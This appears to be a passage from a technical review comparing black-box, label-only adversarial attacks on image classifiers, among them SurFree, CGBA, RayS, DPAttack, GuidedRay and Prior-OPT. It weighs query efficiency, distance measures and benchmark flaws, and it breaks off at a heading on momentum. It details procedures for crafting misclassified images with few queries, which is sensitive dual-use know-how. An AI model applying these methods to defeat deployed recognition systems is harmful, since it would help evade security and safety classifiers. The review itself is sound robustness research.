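On a flat boundary the normal is the same everywhere, so an estimate stays valid as the attack moves. On a curved boundary, the normal at the current point can differ a lot from the direction of the shortest path. CGBA's noise is 0.0002 per pixel value, so its queries give information only about the boundary near the current point. SurFree queries points up to 30° from the current direction. These queries reveal less about the boundary's slope, but each one that gets a wrong label is an adversarial example closer to the source.

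Extra probes may also help less than the formula suggests. Sun measured an error within the search plane of 48° with 10 initial probes, about 40° with 30, and 38° with 40.

But curvature can also favour estimating the direction. Sun found that the boundary in CGBA's search planes was somewhat flatter when the attack used more probes, an advantage that random planes lack. The average log curvature fell from 1.79 with 10 initial probes to 1.49 with 40. This effect is small compared with the standard deviation of individual measurements, which was about 1.1, but an analysis of variance over the four probe settings gave p = 0.002.

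HopSkipJump also gets one bit from each probe, so it can be used to test the flat model. By the same arithmetic, its distance after 2,000 queries would be less than half of SurFree's. In the full-space tests by Xu and colleagues, its distance was still larger than SurFree's at that point on both the Swin Transformer and Inception-v4, and the mean distances were still between 34 and 46. The flat model evidently predicts poorly while the boundary point is that far from the source, and an attacker with a small query budget uses most of its queries there.

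### SurFree against CGBA on ImageNet

Reza and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of four models. The table gives SurFree's median distances first, then CGBA's.

| Model | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.44, 6.03 | 4.42, 2.55 | 1.58, 0.86 | 0.97, 0.59 |
| VGG16 | 6.01, 3.99 | 3.18, 1.86 | 1.24, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.50 |
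| ResNet-101 | 10.47, 7.89 | 5.62, 3.38 | 1.79, 1.02 | 1.11, 0.66 |
| ViT | 14.96, 10.62 | 6.90, 3.53 | 2.53, 1.10 | 1.61, 0.78 |

CGBA's median distance is lower than SurFree's in every case, by 25% to 34% after 1,000 queries and by 40% to 49% after 2,500. On ResNet-50, CGBA needs about half as many queries to reach roughly the same distance. It reaches 2.55 with 2,500 queries, while SurFree needs 5,000 to reach 2.65. CGBA's lead is smaller than the flat model predicts. SurFree's distance on ResNet-50 is 1.4 times CGBA's after 1,000 queries and 1.8 times after 10,000, while the model predicts 2.2 and 2.4 times.

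The results of the other attacks in the same test make it hard to credit the estimate alone. HopSkipJump also estimates the normal, but it trailed SurFree at every budget on all four models. GeoDA was level with SurFree on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, at 8.41, but far behind after 20,000, at 2.20. SurFree's original claim concerned HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA, and these results largely support it for HopSkipJump and GeoDA, the two that Reza and colleagues included. However, they refute the broader claim that no estimate can be worth its queries.

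The Triangle Attack, which doesn't estimate the normal either, did surprisingly well at the smallest budget. After 1,000 queries, its median on ViT was 8.86, below CGBA's 10.62, and on ResNet-101 the two were almost equal. CGBA-H was slightly better than the Triangle Attack on both models. The Triangle Attack then almost stopped improving, and its median on ResNet-50 was still 4.73 after 20,000 queries. So an attack that doesn't estimate the normal can compete with CGBA at 1,000 queries, but neither of the two such attacks tested here can at 10,000.

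Reza and colleagues' tables start at 1,000 queries, where SurFree's intended range ends. Maho and colleagues found that SurFree's lead over older attacks was largest in the first 750 queries. CGBA completes only about six iterations in 500 queries, and medians at 1,000 queries and above don't show whether it already leads by then.

### A smaller gap on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Reza and colleagues ran both attacks in the full space, so neither could benefit from a better choice of subspace. The table gives the median distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images.

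| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SurFree | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.163 | 0.140 |
| PreActResNet-18 | CGBA | 0.409 | 0.237 | 0.184 | 0.152 | 0.135 |
| WRN-40 | SurFree | 0.493 | 0.262 | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.119 |
| WRN-40 | CGBA | 0.498 | 0.245 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

CGBA leads by at most about 12%. SurFree leads by 1% on WRN-40 after 1,000 queries, as Reza and colleagues acknowledge, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

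After 20,000 queries, both attacks have probably come close to the nearest adversarial example they can find, so a small gap is unsurprising. That doesn't explain why they nearly tied after 1,000 queries, when both were still at least three times as far from the source as they would end up. Under the flat model with 3,072 dimensions, SurFree should be about twice as far from the source as CGBA at that point.

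SurFree may have kept one advantage in these tests. Its standard version draws less noise at frequencies where the picture has little detail, and an attacker can leave this shaping on without discarding any frequencies. If it was on, SurFree favoured some directions while CGBA treated them all alike. If it was off, the tie suggests that at small query budgets the estimate saves about as many queries as it uses.

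### How much of the lead comes from the subspace

In the ImageNet comparison, CGBA kept the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction and SurFree kept half, its default. Reza and colleagues also varied this share for both attacks in tests on 100 pictures. The table gives the median distances.

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 1,000 queries | SurFree, 10,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 queries |
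|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 84,672 | 8.93 | 10.49 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| Half | 37,632 | 8.44 | 7.02 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| A quarter | 9,408 | 9.88 | 5.29 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| An eighth | 2,352 | 9.29 | 4.72 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| A twelfth | about 1,000 | 10.42 | 4.81 | 1.71 | 1.41 |

Reza and colleagues write that CGBA does significantly better than SurFree in all cases, but their results contain an exception. With three quarters of the frequencies and 1,000 queries, SurFree reached 8.93 and CGBA 10.49 (lower is better).

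CGBA's distance after 1,000 queries more than halves as the subspace shrinks from three quarters to an eighth, whereas SurFree's barely changes. The flat model can't explain this difference, because it predicts that both attacks benefit equally from a smaller n. The most likely reason is again SurFree's shaping, which already reduces the noise at high frequencies, so removing them altogether makes little difference. The ablation by Maho and colleagues is consistent with this. After they switched to 8 × 8 blocks, using a quarter of the coefficients instead of half changed the distance by less than one unit.

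CGBA's lead depends on its subspace at 1,000 queries but not at 10,000, where it leads at every subspace size. Even in the largest space, its distance is 27% lower than SurFree's. This is the best evidence that the estimate itself is worth its queries once the budget is large enough.

However, the evidence is flawed because SurFree's medians with half of the frequencies may come from the main test on 1,000 pictures, not from the sample of 100. All four, at 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries, match the main test's medians to two decimal places, which is unlikely with two different samples. By contrast, CGBA's medians in its standard setting differ between the tests. At 1,000 queries, its median was 5.29 on the 100 pictures and 6.03 on the 1,000, so the small sample may have been easier.

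Because the formula depends on q/n, halving the number of dimensions improves an estimate as much as doubling the number of probes, provided that the smaller space still contains the useful part of the normal. Later attacks have reduced the dimensions in this way. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* draws its noise in the input space of an image generator, so n is the number of generator inputs. It adds the resulting change in the generated picture to the source image, queries the classifier and averages the noise according to the labels, much as CGBA does.

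### The missing row in a large comparison

The comparison by Xu and colleagues covers more attacks than the one by Reza and colleagues, and could easily be mistaken for proof that estimating the normal is far better. The table shows its mean distances for the four attacks relevant here, all untargeted and run on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Estimates the normal | Uses a subspace | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
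|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | yes | no | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| SurFree | no | no | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| QEBA | yes | yes | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | yes | yes | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |

On Inception-v4, CGBA-H's distance after 2,000 queries is 61% lower than SurFree's. But CGBA-H differs from SurFree both in estimating the normal and in working in a subspace. QEBA, which is close to HopSkipJump plus a subspace, has a distance 63% lower than HopSkipJump's. On the Swin Transformer, CGBA-H's distance is 15% lower than SurFree's, and QEBA's is 32% lower than HopSkipJump's. The subspace alone could therefore account for all of CGBA-H's advantage over SurFree at 2,000 queries on both models.

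Xu and colleagues also ran their own accelerated attack with and without restricting it to a subspace, and the restriction reduced its distance on Inception-v4 from 46.60 to 25.02. Their table clearly marks which attacks use a subspace, so it isn't misleading in itself, but it doesn't include a run of SurFree with the 8 × 8 blocks that Maho and colleagues intended for ImageNet.

Among attacks that both estimate the normal and use a subspace, the search method matters much less. CGBA-H is 6% to 9% ahead of QEBA after 2,000 queries and about 11% behind it after 10,000. CGBA-H is the variant for targeted attacks, so plain CGBA might have done slightly better at 10,000 queries.

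### An experiment that would settle it

Both groups have released their code, so a direct test would take little work. The simplest design is a single attack with one adjustable setting, the number of probes per iteration. With zero probes, the attacker draws a random plane and tests both sides of the current direction, as in SurFree. If the number starts at 30 and grows with the square root of the iteration number, the attacker chooses the plane as in CGBA. The source images, first boundary points, circle search and tolerance would stay the same.

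The random directions and the probes would also have to come from the same distribution. The test should cover at least three distributions: all pixel values, the lowest quarter of the frequencies, and SurFree's shaped 8 × 8 blocks. Testing CGBA with shaped blocks would be particularly informative, because much of SurFree's original lead came from them.

Researchers should record the distance from the first query and repeat every attack with several random seeds. If the flat model were right, using even six probes per iteration would beat using none in every space and at almost every budget. If Maho and colleagues are right about small budgets, the version without probes should be ahead for the first several hundred queries, even in the subspace that suits CGBA best.

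A smaller test could measure when the estimate becomes worth its queries. Researchers would collect boundary points at different distances from their source images. From each point, they would use 50 queries either for SurFree's steps or for one iteration of CGBA. If SurFree made more progress far from the source and CGBA made more close to it, an attacker could start with random planes and switch to estimates at the distance where both methods make equal progress.

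## Does the choice of distance decide which attack looks best?

RayS is missing from the tables that compare SurFree with CGBA because RayS minimises L-infinity distance, while the other two minimise L2 distance. Mahmood and Rathbun's survey, *Back in Black*, covers RayS and SurFree, but it appeared two years before CGBA. It also can't rank RayS against SurFree, because its rules allow comparisons only between papers that use the same distance measure. BlackboxBench includes RayS among its 13 label-only attacks, but neither SurFree nor CGBA. Liu and colleagues tested all three, but RayS only under an L-infinity limit and the other two only under an L2 limit.

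### One boundary, two shortest changes

The four-value classifier from the section on RayS has weights w = (4, −1, 2, −3), and its label flips when the weighted sum of the changes reaches 1. The smallest change that flips the label depends on the distance measure.

| Change | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.133, −0.033, 0.067, −0.1) | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

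The first change follows the normal vector, which CGBA tries to estimate. The second is the corner that RayS finds. Each is the best possible change by one measure and the worse of the two by the other.

For any flat boundary with normal vector w, the best corner's L2 distance is √d‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times the minimum L2 distance. The change along the normal has an L-infinity distance ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂² times the minimum L-infinity distance. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w, ‖w‖₂ is its length and ‖w‖∞ is its largest absolute value. In the example, the two multipliers are 1.10 and 1.33.

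On ImageNet the two factors are further apart. Liu and colleagues found that gradient values, averaged over 1,000 pictures, roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. For 150,528 Gaussian values, the best corner is about 25% farther away in L2 than the minimum. The change along the normal is about 3.7 times the minimum in L-infinity, because a few of its values are very large. The gradients of single pictures are probably more uneven, which would raise both factors.

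This calculation compares perfect searches, and real attacks fall far short of that, but it suggests that an attack built for L2 loses more under an L-infinity limit than a sign-flipping attack does under an L2 limit.

### RayS under an L-infinity limit

Liu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 using 200 ImageNet pictures, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Their attack, DPAttack, adds a better starting direction to the sign flipping of RayS and ADBA. The table gives the success rates. The DPAttack results are for the version that adapts to each picture.

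| Attack | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.0% | 21.0% |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

All three sign-flipping attacks do far better than the two that estimate the normal vector. The order among the three at 1,000 queries is less certain, because with 200 pictures a success rate near 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. ADBA's lead over RayS is probably real, since it was larger in the ADBA paper's test on 1,000 pictures.

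SurFree and CGBA weren't in this test, but their published L2 distances allow a rough estimate. If the changes to a picture's 150,528 values are normally distributed, the largest is typically about 4.6 times their root mean square. For smooth changes, which have fewer independent values, the factor is closer to 4. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 then corresponds to an L2 distance of 4.2 to 4.9. In Reza and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, CGBA's median distance reached that range between 1,000 and 2,500 queries, and SurFree's reached it around 2,500. RayS needed 200 to 300 queries for half of the pictures in the tests by Chen and Gu and by Liu and colleagues, and about 720 in the ADBA paper's rerun.

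TtBA's results make the estimate more credible. Like CGBA, it estimates the normal, and it passed 50% between 1,000 and 3,000 queries.

The sign-flipping attacks aren't always the best under this distance. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit and a VGG-16 network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 24.5% of the pictures within 50 queries and RayS on 8.0%. They were level at about 250 queries, and at 1,000 RayS led by 91.0% to 47.0%. The size of the lead also depends on the target model. Against a large CLIP model, which matches pictures to text descriptions, RayS succeeded on 51.0% of pictures within 1,000 queries and TtBA on 32.5%, a lead of 18.5 points, compared with 57 points on ResNet-50.

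### SurFree and CGBA under an L2 limit

For L2 distance, Liu and colleagues set a limit of 5 on ImageNet. Their table gives success rates after 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but they left out RayS, so it doesn't directly compare all three attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 9.5%, 10.0% | 5.5%, 9.5% | 11.5%, 29.5% |
| Tangent Attack | 25.0%, 61.5% | 22.0%, 66.0% | 22.0%, 55.5% |
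| SurFree | 26.0%, 52.0% | 22.5%, 53.0% | 19.5%, 47.0% |
| CGBA | 18.0%, 34.0% | 19.5%, 37.0% | 27.0%, 52.5% |
| DPAttack | 44.5%, 63.5% | 44.0%, 66.5% | 38.5%, 62.0% |

DPAttack leads at 1,000 queries on all three models, although Liu and colleagues designed it mainly for L-infinity distance. If it changes every value by the same amount, an L2 limit of 5 allows a change of only 0.013 per value, about a quarter of what the L-infinity test allowed. Its success suggests that searching among sign patterns doesn't seriously hurt an attack under L2. But DPAttack also has a better start than RayS, so we can't assume RayS would do as well.

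SurFree beats CGBA on the two convolutional networks but loses to it on the vision transformer. The convolutional results contradict those of Reza and colleagues, but they are weak evidence against CGBA because several attacks did much worse in these tests than in earlier ones.

On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump brought only 10.0% of the pictures within a distance of 5 after 5,000 queries, although its median distance was 2.30 in the tests by Chen and colleagues. CGBA brought 34.0% within 5, although its median was already 2.55 after 2,500 queries in the tests by Reza and colleagues. The Tangent Attack brought six times as many pictures within 5 as HopSkipJump did here, but the two were almost level in those earlier tests.

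The settings may explain part of this. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes per estimate by default, so it can't complete even one estimate with fewer than 100 queries. Liu and colleagues therefore tuned this number for HopSkipJump, the Tangent Attack and Bounce. A number that suits very small budgets could make these attacks perform worse at 5,000 queries. Liu and colleagues don't mention tuning CGBA. Different network weights could also make the test harder for every attack.

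The table of query counts contains at least one error. On DenseNet-121 with a budget of 500 queries, it gives the Tangent Attack a median of 150 and an average of 490. With that median, the average can't exceed about 325. The same 490 appears in the row for 1,000 queries, so someone probably copied it.

### A rough comparison at a loose limit

Changing each value by at most 0.05 gives an L2 distance of at most 19.4 on ImageNet, so every RayS success under the L-infinity limit also counts as a success under an L2 limit of 19.4. RayS therefore succeeded on at least 89.5% of the pictures at this L2 limit after 1,000 queries. The Triangle Attack paper reports 87% for SurFree at the same limit and budget, though on a ResNet-18 and different pictures. At this loose limit, the two attacks look about equally good even in L2 distance, which SurFree is designed to minimize.

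Stricter limits are harder to judge because Chen and Gu stopped each attack as soon as it reached a radius of 0.05 per value. RayS would need a radius of 0.016 to match CGBA's median of 6.03 after 1,000 queries.

An evaluator could answer this question without extra queries by measuring both the L2 and L-infinity distance of every misclassified image an attack finds, and recording the smallest of each as the attack runs.

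### RayS in BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks in BlackboxBench under both distances, including those designed for only one. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, RayS appears in only one of the two tables for untargeted attacks, evidently the one for L-infinity distance. The table below gives the success rate, average queries and median queries on ResNet-50. The Sign Flip Attack gradually shrinks the change to the image and randomly flips some of its signs, and CISA uses a substitute model.

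| Attack | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign Flip Attack | 100%, 203, 120 | not listed |
| RayS | 100%, 512, 339 | not listed |
| CISA | 100%, 1,033, 467 | 100%, 256, 124 |
| QEBA | 100%, 1,332, 576 | 100%, 1,093, 482 |
| Sign-OPT | 96%, 1,803, 1,560 | 100%, 1,367, 1,225 |
| HopSkipJump | 91%, 1,906, 1,025 | 90%, 2,692, 1,557 |
| Triangle Attack | not listed | 100%, 487, 225 |

RayS needs about half as many queries as CISA under L-infinity, but CISA itself needs only a quarter as many under L2 as it does under L-infinity. Zheng and colleagues call CISA the best label-only attack in all four of their settings and RayS the best that relies on random search. Both claims are based on ImageNet, and neither holds for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, where the Sign Flip Attack performs much better than both attacks.

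The limits in the two columns aren't equally strict. Zheng and colleagues give limits of 0.03 for L-infinity and 3 for L2. On ImageNet, changing every pixel value by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of 11.6, so the L2 limit is almost four times as strict for this kind of change. On CIFAR-10, the same change gives an L2 distance of only 1.7, so the L2 limit would be the looser one.

Their closest measurement to L2 for RayS is a plot of the mean squared change, made by running the L-infinity versions of the attacks on ImageNet. RayS and the Sign Flip Attack both reached low values with relatively few queries.

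RayS also succeeds on every CIFAR-10 picture in the leaderboard's targeted test, with a median of 1,254 queries. Yuan and colleagues measured a success rate of 38.9% with up to 5,000 queries. A likely reason for the gap is that BlackboxBench's common procedure starts label-only attacks from an image that already has the target label, while the original RayS has no such starting image. BlackboxBench also allows up to 100,000 queries, but that can't explain the gap, because most of the successes there took far fewer than 5,000.

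### How an average can reward failure

Most papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, so an attack that succeeds on just the easiest pictures seems to need few queries. For example, HopSkipJump's low median query count in Chen and Gu's test on ResNet-50 covered only the easiest fifth of the pictures.

The last column of the table adjusts the figures from Liu and colleagues' L-infinity test by counting each failure as 1,000 queries, the full budget.

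| Attack | Success rate | Average over successes | Average with failures as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce, random start | 18.5% | 110 | 835 |
| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 164 | 829 |
| TtBA | 32.5% | 414 | 810 |
| RayS | 89.5% | 312 | 384 |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 163 | 217 |
| DPAttack | 97.5% | 131 | 153 |

Bounce has the lowest average query count over successful attacks, but it also has the lowest success rate and ranks last when failures are included. HopSkipJump seems to need about half as many queries as RayS when only successes are counted, but it needs more than twice as many when its failures are included.

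The same attack can also look less efficient simply because a larger query budget lets it succeed more often. With a budget of 200 queries, RayS used an average of 109 and succeeded on 51% of the pictures. With a budget of 5,000, it used an average of 522 and succeeded on all of them.

Success rates at several budgets avoid this problem if they come from the same pictures. RayS draws no random numbers, so on a fixed set of pictures its success rate can't fall as the budget grows. Yet in the CLIP test its success rate fell from 96.5% at 30,000 queries to 95.5% at 40,000, and its average query count fell from 3,024 to 1,211. The two results probably come from different pictures or settings.

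Zheng and colleagues drew five random samples of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with one picture per class, and found that the attacks ranked the same in all five. Results for single pictures varied widely, so smaller samples are less reliable.

### Means, medians and thresholds

Means and medians can rank two attacks differently. In the L-infinity column of BlackboxBench, Sign-OPT has a lower mean than HopSkipJump (1,803 queries against 1,906) but a much higher median (1,560 against 1,025). HopSkipJump needs fewer queries on a typical picture but very many on a few. The mean matters more to an attacker who pays for every query and has many pictures to alter.

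The distance limit that defines success also varies widely. Reza and colleagues use an L2 distance of 2.5 on ImageNet, which is an average change of 1.6 steps out of 255 per pixel value. Xu and colleagues use √(0.001·d), which is about 12.3 for pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and 16.4 for 299 × 299, or an average change of 8 steps per pixel value at either size. A success rate of 90% therefore means little without its limit. Changing the limit can also reverse a ranking. In the Triangle Attack paper, SurFree was ahead of GeoDA at a limit of 3.9 and behind it at 19.4.

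Picture size can reverse a comparison between models. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, SurFree's mean L2 distance after 2,000 queries was larger on Inception-v4 than on the Swin Transformer, so Inception-v4 looks harder to attack. But at the models' usual picture sizes, the average is about 19 steps per value for Inception-v4 (299 pixels) and 23 for the Swin Transformer (224 pixels), so by that measure the Swin Transformer is harder.

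Rankings also change from one network to another, as those of CGBA and SurFree did between ResNet-50 and ViT-B-32. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026) lists inconsistent performance across networks and long running times as weaknesses of earlier label-only attacks.

When attacks are limited to few queries, even the starting image can decide a comparison. Liu and colleagues ran Bounce with 50 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, starting either from random noise or from a picture of another class. On ResNet-50, it succeeded on 6.0% of the pictures when it started from noise and 17.0% when it started from a picture of another class. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, noise was the better start, with 24.5% success against 14.0%.

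## Do a better start or a substitute model matter more than the search?

RayS, SurFree and CGBA begin with almost no knowledge of the target. In an untargeted attack, RayS first changes every pixel value by the same amount, and the other two can start from random noise. Liu and colleagues argue that these starts make no use of what an attacker knows before the first query. The attacker can analyse the source image and may have other models that share some of the target's weaknesses. Maho and colleagues took the opposite view when they built SurFree, arguing that an attacker should avoid relying on any stand-in for the target. Using a guess about the target saves queries if the guess is good, but can otherwise waste them or misdirect the search.

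### A first direction from the picture itself

DPAttack flips signs as RayS does, but computes its first direction from the source image. This takes four steps and no queries:

1. Separate the picture into brightness and two colour channels, cut each into small blocks (8 × 8 pixels, for example) and apply the discrete cosine transform to every block.
2. For each frequency, measure how much its coefficient varies from block to block.
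3. Draw random noise that varies by the same amount at each frequency, and transform it back into pixels.
4. Keep only the sign of each value.

The idea came from a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Liu and colleagues added noise to one frequency at a time and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. The models were generally most sensitive at low frequencies, where pictures also vary most. On the vision transformer ViT-B-32, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the colours. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colours but only 0.03 for brightness, so the rationale fails for brightness on that model. This is a serious gap because every model they tested was far more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

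The start works well on ResNet-50 all the same. The table gives the L-infinity distance at which each first direction reaches the boundary.

| First direction | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ones (RayS) | 0.518 | 0.533 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 |
| Towards a picture of another class | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| Alternating runs of +1 and −1 | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| Towards random coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 |
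| DPAttack's frequency noise | 0.078 | 0.069 |

DPAttack's starting point is already most of the way to the limit of 0.05. But the alternating runs don't depend on the picture, and their median is almost as low as DPAttack's. Most of the gain seems to come from using patches of equal sign, which all-ones and pixel-by-pixel noise both lack. The frequency statistics mainly help on pictures where the simpler pattern does badly.

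DPAttack's first direction also consists largely of such patches. With 8 × 8 blocks, Liu and colleagues count about 11,000 runs of equal signs for an ImageNet picture, compared with about 9,400 if every block had one random sign per channel.

They also offer a proof that the frequency noise agrees with the gradient's sign more often than chance, but it depends on a positive correlation between the noise and the gradient, which the attack as described doesn't have. The attacker draws the noise without knowing the gradient, so any pattern and its opposite are equally likely, and the average correlation is zero. Matching the frequencies can strengthen the correlation in either direction, which may be enough in an untargeted attack, where many directions lead to some wrong label.

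### Separating the start from the search

DPAttack also changes the search. RayS and ADBA cut the pixel values into blocks of equal size regardless of the current signs, so a block can contain parts of several patches. DPAttack treats each run of identical signs as a unit and flips groups of units that began with the same sign. Liu and colleagues tested both searches with each start, on 200 pictures with 500 queries. The table gives the success rates on a vision transformer and on a WideResNet-50 trained to resist attacks.

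| Model | Search | Gaussian noise | Picture of another class | All ones | Frequency noise | DPAttack's full start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | equal blocks | 52.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| Vision transformer | runs | 70.5% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Robust WideResNet-50 | equal blocks | 16.5% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust WideResNet-50 | runs | 42.0% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |

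The full start uses either the frequency noise or a smoothed version of the coloured squares, whichever is closer to the boundary. With the older search, the full start beats all-ones by three pictures out of 200 on the transformer and loses by 16 on the robust model. The new search doesn't help all-ones, because a direction without sign changes has no runs to follow. Together, the full start and the new search gain 10 points on the transformer and 5.5 on the robust model. A start much closer to the boundary therefore helps little if the search then breaks up the pattern that made it close.

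Whether the start or the search matters more also depends on the query budget. Going back to equal blocks lowered DPAttack's success rate on ViT-B-32 by at most 2.5 points with up to 100 queries, 11 points with 300, and half a point with 10,000. In the first few dozen queries, success depends almost entirely on the start. On ResNet-50, DPAttack with a preset block size succeeded on 37% of the pictures within ten queries, while RayS succeeded on 2%. By 5,000 queries, both had succeeded on every picture.

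One version of DPAttack adapts its block size to each picture, which takes about 15 queries on standard models and about 25 on robust ones. It tests all candidate sizes at the same distance and keeps those that still give a wrong label as the distance shrinks, so it doesn't need a separate binary search for each size.

Liu and colleagues also tested noise tuned too closely to one model. Putting all the noise into the one frequency to which ResNet-50 was most sensitive raised success on ResNet-50 by 8.5 points with 50 queries and by 5 points with 500, but lowered it on the vision transformer by as much as 21 points. Noise that followed one model's whole sensitivity curve also did worse on the transformer, by 8 and 5 points. Basing the noise on the picture's own statistics sacrifices some of the gain on a known model to reduce the loss on an unknown one.

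### Finding the target class

A poor start does more harm in a targeted attack, where RayS usually finds no direction that reaches the target class on ImageNet. GuidedRay, by Yuan and colleagues, uses the same search as RayS but starts from a picture of the target class. It subtracts the source image from this picture and uses the signs of the differences as its starting direction. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class at one of 200 distances tested, compared with 0.5% of directions towards pictures of other classes.

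Most of these directions still fail, so GuidedRay tries many. It adds noise to the target picture, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours, and each result gives a new direction. The attacker tests each direction with one query, at the same L2 distance from the source as the altered picture, and moves on if the label isn't the target class.

Variety among the directions matters more than the quality of each one. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 similar directions with sets of 200 varied ones. Almost the same share of directions reached the target class, 38% in the similar sets and 40% in the varied sets. But 27% of the similar sets contained no working direction, compared with 2% of the varied sets, because directions similar to a failed one tend to fail too.

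They also replaced RayS's search with a crude one that flips randomly chosen blocks, to find out how much the start contributes. The table gives targeted success rates within 5,000 queries at an L-infinity limit of 0.03.

| Start | Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% |
| GuidedRay | random blocks | 69.5% | 23.2% |
| GuidedRay | RayS | 81.0% | 30.4% |

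A good start with a crude search clearly beats a poor start with a good search. At 500 queries on CIFAR-10, however, the crude search removes nearly all of the advantage over RayS. The good start with a crude search succeeds 5.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for RayS and 14.4% for the full GuidedRay. Taking the signs from a single target image, without trying variations, improved RayS only modestly.

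On ImageNet, success depended almost entirely on the start. GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of the pictures within 5,000 queries. In a separate test of the first stage alone, it found a working direction for only 42.0% with 10,000 queries, so almost every attack that found one succeeded. The success rate rose to 57.9% with three target pictures and 77.4% with thirty. The limit on changes to each pixel value was 0.2, or 51 of the 255 steps, so the changes are easy to see. Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with HopSkipJump, the Tangent Attack and three others, but not with CGBA.

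They report that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of the directions taken from unaltered target pictures on ImageNet, which looks wrong. That is more than four times as many as a scan of 200 distances accepts, and a test at one distance should not exceed the scan by that much. At that rate, it is also hard to see how the first stage could fail on 58% of the pictures after up to 10,000 tries. The success rates don't depend on this figure.

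GuidedRay's advantage almost disappears in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. In these attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay starts from noise added to the source image, and it and RayS each succeeded on 67.6% of the pictures within 1,000 queries.

Attacks that minimise L2 distance, including CGBA, can also start a targeted attack from a picture of the target class. An attacker with several such pictures can find the best one in few queries by using RayS's single-query check. For each new picture, the attacker queries the point in its direction at the best distance so far, and runs a binary search only if the label is the target class. With 50 pictures in random order, an average of 4.5 need a search. At 15 queries per search, choosing the best picture takes just under 120 queries on average. Benchmarks that give every attack the same first picture, such as the one by Xu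 and colleagues, don't measure any gain from this choice.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

A substitute model can help throughout an attack. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* introduces Prior-OPT, which builds on Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT estimates how to turn the current direction by testing small random changes, using one query for each.

Prior-OPT adds a direction from the substitute to the random ones. The attacker finds the substitute's boundary along the current direction, which takes no queries to the target, and computes the gradient of the substitute's class scores there. This gradient gives the turn that shrinks the substitute's radius fastest. The attacker then uses binary search to measure how much the target's radius changes when the current direction turns that way, and does the same for the combined random directions. Each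 gets a weight in proportion to the measured change, so an irrelevant gradient should get a weight near zero.

Suppose the substitute's gradient has cosine a with the true one, and the attacker also makes q random probes in d dimensions. The expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is then roughly

a² + (1 − a²) × 2q/(πd).

A substitute whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target model's gradient is as useful as about 2,400 random probes on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. If the attack searched a 9,408-dimensional subspace that contained the whole gradient, about 150 probes would be as useful as the substitute. A substitute should therefore help less when the attack already searches a good subspace.

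According to the same paper, one substitute improves the estimate if its squared cosine is above about 2/(πd), or a cosine of 0.002 on ImageNet. This threshold assumes equal numbers of directions, but the substitute's direction needs a binary search while a random one needs a single query. If the search takes 20 queries, the break-even cosine rises to about 0.009, which is still very low.

The exact measurement justifies its extra queries when the substitute is good. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that needs fewer queries, uses one query for the substitute's direction and one for each random direction, so it gives them all the same weight. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 picture, including the substitute's direction this way improves the estimate only if the cosine lies between 0.014 and 0.611. Above 0.611, the attacker would do better to follow the substitute's gradient alone, because the random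 directions dilute it.

### Adding momentum

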